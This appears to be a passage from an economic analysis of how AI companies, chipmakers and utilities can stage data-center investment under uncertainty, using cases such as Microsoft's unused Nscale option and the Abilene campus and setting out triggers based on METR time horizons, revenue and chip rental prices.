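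### Racing a rival

In their general model, McDonald and Siegel represent the threat of a better product as a chance that the project suddenly becomes worthless. This has the same effect as a higher discount rate. With invented values of 40% for σ, zero for α and 10% for r, a firm should wait until the benefits are about 2.4 times the cost. If there is also roughly a 20% chance each year that a rival makes the project worthless, the firm should invest once the benefits are 1.7 times the cost. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of this research, likewise concludes that the threat of entry favors earlier investment, but notes that this approach doesn't explain why the rival enters.

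Suppose two rival companies face the data center decision above. If only one builds now, it takes the whole market and receives $320 million after good news, while the other loses the $15 million it spent on land. If both build now or both wait, each gets the same average profit as before. The table shows one company's average profit.

| | Rival waits | Rival builds now |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | $27 million | −$15 million |
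| Company builds now | $46 million | $6 million |

The company does better by building now, whether or not its rival waits, and the same is true of the rival. So both build, and each makes $6 million on average instead of the $27 million it could have made if both had waited.

This result depends on the latecomer getting nothing. If it could still receive more than $147.5 million after good news, it would do better to wait when its rival builds, so one company might lead and the other follow. Weeds (1999), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, finds a similar outcome when two firms can invest in competing research. She also finds an outcome in which both firms wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that investing would set off the race. Rivals may also wait to learn from each other. *A Reverse War of Attrition* (2026) cites earlier work by Hoppe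 in which doubts about a new technology lead firms to compete to be second instead of first.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that AGI leaves almost no room for waiting. In Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI gains a decisive advantage and the second gets roughly nothing. Deployment could also cause a catastrophe that harms both players equally, whoever is responsible. A player who expects the rival to deploy faces that danger whether or not they wait, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players haven't started racing and can both agree to hold back if the expected harm exceeds the advantage of being first.

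Tan's argument about deploying AGI applies less well to building data centers, because a site that opens second can still sell compute. Anthropic had ordered too little compute, yet its revenue kept growing quickly in 2026. But if the first company to reach AGI gained a lasting lead, a shortage of compute just beforehand could hurt a company far more than Anthropic's shortage hurt Anthropic.

*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), models the buildout as a competition among companies for a few dominant positions. It estimates that they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society, or around three times as much if demand responds less to price. Committing early, with borrowed money, also makes a bust more likely. According to Fortune (2026), the BIS warned in its annual report that this competition exposes every firm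 to the same disappointment.

Part of what a company gains by building first is revenue that its rivals lose, so building early can be right for the company and still waste money overall. Competition can also keep companies from stopping. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI developers would all like to stop, but none wants to stop first. If they are slow to notice that a rival has stopped, they may never stop.

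Power often takes the longest to get but is a small part of a data center's cost, while the chips are most of the cost and go in last. A company that fears its rivals can therefore hurry to secure power and still wait for news before buying chips.

### Microsoft's option in Texas

Nscale, a British company that rents out AI compute, planned its Texas campus in phases. Nscale (2025) announced that it would first supply Microsoft with about 240 megawatts, starting in the third quarter of 2026. Microsoft got an option on another 700 megawatts from late 2027.

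Microsoft decided not to use its option to expand the Texas data center deal, which could have been worth tens of billions of dollars to Nscale. A person quoted by Kalia in *Microsoft will not expand Texas data center deal with UK's Nscale* said Microsoft made the decision several months before the news came out in November 2026. The first phase isn't affected. Nscale disputes some of the details and says the option covered about 500 megawatts on its own land, according to Infobae's *Microsoft rechazó duplicar su contrato con Nscale* (2026).

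Microsoft reportedly passed because the site was still waiting for approval of its power connection, according to Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft Reportedly Steps Back From Renewing Data Center Contract With Nvidia-Backed Nscale*. If so, the decision reveals little about how much AI demand Microsoft expected in 2028, but it shows that a staged plan can depend on whether a site gets power.

Nscale didn't announce a separate charge for the option, so Microsoft may have paid for it through the rent or as part of the wider deal. Nscale took on the risk that Microsoft wouldn't use the option, and now has to find new customers for the second phase. It lost $1 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $141 million, and it needs new contracts to keep borrowing. It was already talking to several possible customers. But Microsoft would be most likely to abandon such an option when demand for compute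 was weak, which is also when Nscale would struggle most to find another customer.

Nscale's contracts give customers other ways out. Anthropic has signed agreements worth up to $44.6 billion, but it can cancel the West Virginia portion without penalty if Nscale misses its delivery dates there. When Nscale filed to sell shares in September, it had no binding commitments yet to finance the West Virginia work. Only $2.6 billion of its $103.4 billion in contracts was active at the end of August, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Passed on Nscale's Texas AI Expansion Option, Reuters Reports* (2026). Delays could therefore turn much of what looks like a firm commitment into an option for the customer.

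### A change of tenant in Abilene

OpenAI and Oracle considered expanding their campus in Abilene, Texas, from 1.2 gigawatts to about two. They dropped the idea in March 2026 after long negotiations with the developer, Crusoe. Financing and OpenAI's frequent changes to its demand forecasts had complicated the talks, according to The Business Times' *Oracle and OpenAI end plans to expand flagship data centre*. Oracle called reports about the site false, but didn't say whether it had dropped the expansion.

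The timing of the power supply may have mattered more. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* reports that the expansion wouldn't have power for about a year, by which time Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, would be available. If OpenAI had committed to current chips, they would have been out of date before the buildings opened.

A company can avoid this by finishing the building first and choosing the chips later. An empty one-gigawatt building and its power equipment lose about $650 million of value a year, before interest, which is far less than idle chips would. The owner also has to design the building for chips that don't exist yet, and will have to pay for a retrofit if it guesses wrong about their power or cooling needs.

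Nvidia paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit on the expansion site and helped look for another tenant, so that the site would use Nvidia's chips rather than a competitor's. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a 700-megawatt site would hold nearly $20 billion of computing equipment. The deposit, less than 1% of that amount, was a cheap way to keep the chance of a large sale.

Microsoft later leased about 700 megawatts there, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft snaps up Texas data center that Oracle and OpenAI left behind*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said he expected a surplus of compute and lower prices by 2027 or 2028, and was looking forward to renting capacity cheaply. Microsoft evidently didn't want to rely entirely on that forecast. That Crusoe found a tenant is little evidence of how it would have fared in the glut Nadella expects.

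### What other kinds of flexibility cost

Cases from earlier in the buildout show four more ways to stay flexible.

| Method | Case | Cost | Who takes the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure power before building | Virginia's new rules for large customers | Up to $1.5 billion of collateral per gigawatt and a 14-year commitment | The utility's other customers, after the commitment ends |
| Sign short leases | Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion | At least $270 million a year in extra interest on $27 billion of debt | The project's investors, beyond what Meta guarantees |
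| Keep the right to resell | A place in a turbine maker's queue, which sold for 16% above the factory price | Money tied up in the reservation | The buyer, who pays extra for earlier delivery |
| Use equipment that can move | xAI's rented turbines in Memphis | Electricity above typical grid prices, and pollution for neighbors | The rental company, which has to find the next customer |

Under Virginia's rules, a company that reserves power and then changes its mind still owes years of payments. This makes a reservation less like an option and makes waiting for news more expensive.

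A short contract can also leave the customer without computing capacity it still needs. SpaceX, for example, might end its agreement with Anthropic to get its chips back just when AGI made them most valuable. A company that wants to avoid both losing capacity it needs and being stuck with capacity it doesn't needs the right to renew as well as the right to leave, and should expect to pay for both.

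Resale is least reliable in a general slump, because a company trying to sell its lease, turbines or chips might find other AI developers doing the same.

### Why chip factories and reactors are harder to stage

A large data center consists of several buildings, and the first can earn money while crews finish the others. In March 2026, two of the eight buildings at Abilene were running AI models. By contrast, a reactor produces no electricity until it is finished, and a chip factory can't make advanced chips until it has a complete set of machines.

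Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data center campus and a chip factory each cost $10 billion. After the owners have spent half the money, they learn that demand will be weak and that each project will be worth only $6 billion when complete. The finished half of the campus is worth $3 billion. Completing the campus would cost another $5 billion but add only $3 billion of value, so its owner stops and loses $2 billion.

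The half-built factory is worth nothing. Spending another $5 billion would turn it into something worth $6 billion, so its owner should finish it, even though the project as a whole will lose $4 billion. The factory will also increase the supply of chips when demand is already weak.

Chip factories and reactors can be built partly in stages. A chipmaker can upgrade an existing factory instead of building a new one, or put up a new building before ordering all the machines. A utility could build several small reactors one after another instead of a single large one.

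Data center companies can wait to order chips only if someone else has already built the factories to make them. The manufacturer has to commit years earlier, with less information, and can't easily stop halfway. If manufacturers refuse to take that risk, chips will run short and prices will jump when good news arrives. Companies that waited may then find the second stage too expensive. Chip buyers can share the risk by paying for factory capacity in advance, but this commits some of the money they were trying to hold back.

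## Signals that should start or stop the next stage

A company with a staged plan has to decide in advance which observations would start or stop the next stage. These observations, or triggers, have to come early enough for the company to respond and be reliable enough to make responding worthwhile.

### Late signals and false alarms

A trigger comes early enough if

time from signal to event ≥ reporting delay + time to decide + lead time

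Suppose a signal appears 18 months before demand for compute surges. If the company notices the signal a month late, takes two months to approve funding and needs 14 months to build, it finishes a month before the surge. If building takes 24 months instead, it finishes nine months after the surge.

False alarms determine how far the company can trust the signal. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a surge is coming once the signal has appeared:

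P(surge | signal) = h × s / (h × s + f × (1 − s))

Here s is the chance of a surge, estimated before looking at the signal, h is the share of surges that the signal precedes, and f is the chance that the signal appears when no surge is coming.

As an invented example, suppose s is 20% and h is 80%. Responding gains $20 billion if a surge follows and loses $10 billion if it doesn't, so the company should respond only if the chance of a surge is above one in three.

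| False-alarm rate (f) | Chance of a surge after the signal | Average value of following the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | $2.4 billion |
| 30% | 40% | $0.8 billion |
| 50% | 29% | −$0.8 billion |

If the false-alarm rate were 50%, the company would do better to ignore the signal, even though it would still precede four out of five surges. A company can often reduce false alarms by waiting for a stronger signal, but that signal comes later.

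### How much notice the time horizon gives

METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time, is a natural candidate because it has grown fairly steadily. Suppose a developer wants a data center open by the time AI can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the horizon has to double

log₂(167/16) ≈ 3.4 times

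The developer has about 24 months' notice at the seven-month doubling time from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, and at four months the notice shrinks to about 14 months. A forum post from early 2026, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that the faster pace would slow in 2026 or 2027, which would put the notice between 14 and 24 months.

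This may be enough time to build a data center, which takes one to two years, but it is far too little for a chip factory, which takes four to five. A chipmaker that waited for AI to reach a 16-hour horizon before building would open its factory two to four years after AI could do month-long tasks.

Some of the notice has probably gone already. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the horizon passed 16 hours that month, the developer has only about 7 months left at the faster pace and 17 at the slower one. A developer that waited for a 64-hour horizon, to be surer of the trend, would lose another two doublings, or 8 to 14 months.

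The time-horizon estimates are also less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, which could add or remove five to eight months of notice.

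*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A doubling time measured while AI was progressing through the easier range is a poor guide to later progress.

No one knows which time horizon matters. METR uses self-contained tasks that a computer can score, and it compares AI with people who are new to the project. A month-long horizon therefore wouldn't mean that AI could do a month of an experienced employee's work. In April, Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary for automating a company's coding from three years to one, at 80% reliability. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. By August,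 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, doubted that any finite horizon was certain to be enough, and added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

METR has since added much longer tasks. Progress on tasks that a computer can check still looks exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports that the capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

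### Five signals compared

The table lists the time horizon and four other signals. For Epoch's index, which combines scores from many AI tests, it uses Anthropic's own version, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figures on automated research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026).

| Signal | What it measures | Delay | Ease of gaming | Latest reading |
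|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Difficulty of well-defined software tasks AI can do | At least 1–2 weeks per model, and METR skips some models | Moderate: METR checks for cheating, but developers can train on similar tasks | About 16 hours or more in May 2026 |
| Epoch's capabilities index | General performance on tests | Misses models that companies keep internal | Moderate: developers can train for the tests | Anthropic's version has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 |
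| Developers' revenue | What customers pay for AI now | Follows capability by the revenue lag | Low, though companies count revenue differently | Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion in October 2026 |
| Chip rental prices | How scarce compute is now | Days to weeks | Low, though averages shift with the mix of chips | Several providers were raising H100 prices in October 2026 |
| Developers' research figures | How much research work AI does | Appear when a company chooses | High: the company defines and often rates the tasks | OpenAI's agents completed 46% of 2–4 hour tasks in October 2026 |

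Developers can game the tests used to compare models. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public leaderboard and released a different version. Tests also become less useful as models improve. On one test covering 57 subjects, scores rose from 43% in 2020 to 86% in 2023, close to the level of human experts, after which the leading models were hard to tell apart.

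Measurements of released models lag behind progress inside the labs. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* describes the estimated speed-up rising from at least 1.5 times to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks, with the last increase coming from the inclusion of unreleased models. Before METR's assessment of Anthropic, someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

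Revenue and rental prices give little advance warning of new capabilities, because customers pay for what AI can already do. They are more useful to a builder who is waiting for demand to grow than to one waiting for a new capability. A company about to order chips, which takes around six months, can learn a lot from the past two quarters of revenue, but a company deciding whether to build a reactor can't.

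### Automated research and faster research

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider long timelines if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. But the share of work that AI does can rise much faster than the pace of research.

In informal polls at Anthropic in October, employees estimated that the company's latest model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found only about a twofold speed-up for the company as a whole. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because a gain in one person's productivity isn't the same as a gain for the company.

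The two figures could both be right. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI makes half of the work 12 times faster but can't help with the rest, such as waiting for experiments to run. The project would then take about 54 days, so research would go only 1.8 times as fast. Even after full automation, the difficulty of dividing work among millions of virtual researchers and combining the results could limit progress, according to a July report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

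Even the twofold estimate may overstate AI's contribution. METR itself cautions, Infobae reports, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration, according to Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but the extra money could have gone to experiments, data or staff.

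AI also appears less capable in real work than in tests. Naam calculates that it succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he adjusts the OpenAI figure for unclear instructions and broken tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 to 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

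The evidence is somewhat better for the optimists at 50% reliability. OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, compared with 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length that agents can handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. But the agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, so their 50% horizon on real research was probably a little under three hours. Going from three hours to a working month takes 5.8 doublings, or about 23 months at the faster pace and 41 at the slower one. A developer that cares about real research may therefore have considerably more time than METR's tests suggest.

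Company averages also hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. But TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't by itself establish faster progress. A trigger should therefore use an independent estimate of how fast AI is improving rather than the share of tasks automated or the amount spent on agents.

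### Forecasts as triggers

Forecasters' dates have moved in both directions, which makes it harder for a planner to rely on them instead of weighing the evidence directly. In late 2025, Kokotajlo moved his date for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. In April 2026, he moved his median for an automated coder (an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers) from late 2029 to mid-2028. His group's dates moved slightly earlier again in August.

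In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts sharply earlier. Kokotajlo had given a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and now the whole group thought it likely in 2027. Less than three months before, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up they inferred from METR's assessment. Other comparisons had suggested slower progress. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and in July Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. Zvi points out that when progress is accelerating, small differences in the rate of acceleration make large differences to the arrival date.

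These milestones aren't the same, but a planner who rebuilt the plan at each change would have ordered a crash build in early 2025, canceled it at the end of the year and started again in April. The planner would have lost their place in the turbine queue by canceling, and by November would have been paying extra to speed up a project that could have been half finished.

A planner who responded to every shift in Metaculus's AGI forecasts would have changed the plan even more often, about every five weeks. Over about three years, the median forecast moved earlier around 17 of the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied and later around the other 13. The long trend was still informative. According to Forethought, forecasters cut the expected time until AGI from roughly 50 years to 5 over about five years.

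A better rule is to recalculate with each new forecast but change the plan only if another is clearly better. In the comparison of three plans, the staged build had the highest average result when the chance of early AGI was between 24% and 51%. Suppose a planner averages three forecasts of that chance, 10%, 20% and 50%, and gets 27%. If the most confident group raises its forecast from 50% to 80%, the average rises to 37%, and the staged build is still the best plan. Because switching costs money, the planner should not switch just because another plan's average result is slightly higher.

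Forecasts also draw on evidence the planner may already have counted. METR's time horizon was a main reason for the April change, and METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest reason for the November change. In the false-alarm example, suppose two independent signals each have a 30% false-alarm rate, and the company responds only if both appear. The chance of a surge rises from 40% after one signal to 64% after both, and the average value rises from $0.8 billion to $1.8 billion. If the second signal is a forecast based entirely on the first, the company gains nothing by waiting for it.

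### Triggers for a utility

A utility needs years to build power lines and plants, so an AI capability signal that gives 14 to 24 months' notice comes too late to start them. The utility should begin the cheap preparatory work because a surge in demand is plausible, and use triggers to decide when to spend heavily and when to stop. Its revenue comes from electricity customers, so its triggers should measure what those customers have committed to rather than how many applications they have filed.

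The thresholds in both tables below are invented. The utility is planning a line and a substation for one gigawatt.

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| Customers who control their sites post collateral for 300 megawatts | Apply for permits and reserve transformers |
| Customers with long contracts have begun construction on 700 megawatts | Build the line and the substation |
| Contracts for 250 megawatts lapse, or rental prices for older chips fall by 40% in a year | Stop placing new orders and offer the unused capacity to other customers |

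The rental price matters because it could fall before customers break their contracts. A single drop might only mean that better chips have arrived, so it pauses new orders but doesn't cancel work in progress.

### Triggers for an AI developer

The developer's power and buildings take about 18 months, and its chips take about six.

| Observation | Action |
|---|---|
| The time horizon reaches 40 hours on METR's longer tasks, or two independent assessments find AI progress at 1.5 times its old pace | Secure power and start the building |
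| Revenue has grown by at least 25% in each of the last two quarters, and customers are using 85% of the compute set aside for them | Order chips |
| Revenue growth falls below 10% for two quarters, or rental prices fall by 30% in six months | Stop ordering chips, keep the power connection and look for a tenant |
| Safety problems or a government order prevent the release of new models for three months | Postpone chip deliveries until releases resume |

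Either capability signal is enough to start the building, because starting it on a false alarm costs relatively little. Ordering chips on a false alarm would cost far more, so the developer orders them only if revenue and usage both support it. At the end of 2026, METR's assessment would count as one of the two assessments the developer needs. Anthropic's revenue growth of 47% in the third quarter is well above the 25% threshold, and rising H100 prices give no reason to stop.

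### Why companies should set triggers in advance

Evidence about AI progress is usually open to argument when it arrives. Much of what METR saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and METR says researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it. Managers who have spent two years on a campus will tend to prefer the interpretation that keeps the project going, and a long argument leaves less time to act on the signal.

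A company that sets its stopping conditions early can also negotiate contracts to match them. Stopping saves little if the company still has to pay, as Anthropic would under most of its earlier compute commitments.

Sarma and colleagues want planners to tie reassessment to concrete observations but warn against "trip wires" that set off automatic responses. AI has passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single achievement changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to choose beforehand, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. The objection is strong for a government with many possible responses but weaker for a company deciding whether to place one order. When a signal appears, the company could take the cheap steps automatically and decide on the expensive ones within a month. Any manager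 who wanted to override the trigger would have to give reasons in writing.

A trigger can also become impossible to measure reliably. Suppose a developer had decided in February 2026 to start building once METR measured a time horizon of 32 hours. In May it would have found that METR's tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR didn't publish its update with longer tasks until November. So each trigger needs a backup measure and a review date. In the developer's table, independent assessments of AI progress are the backup for the time horizon.
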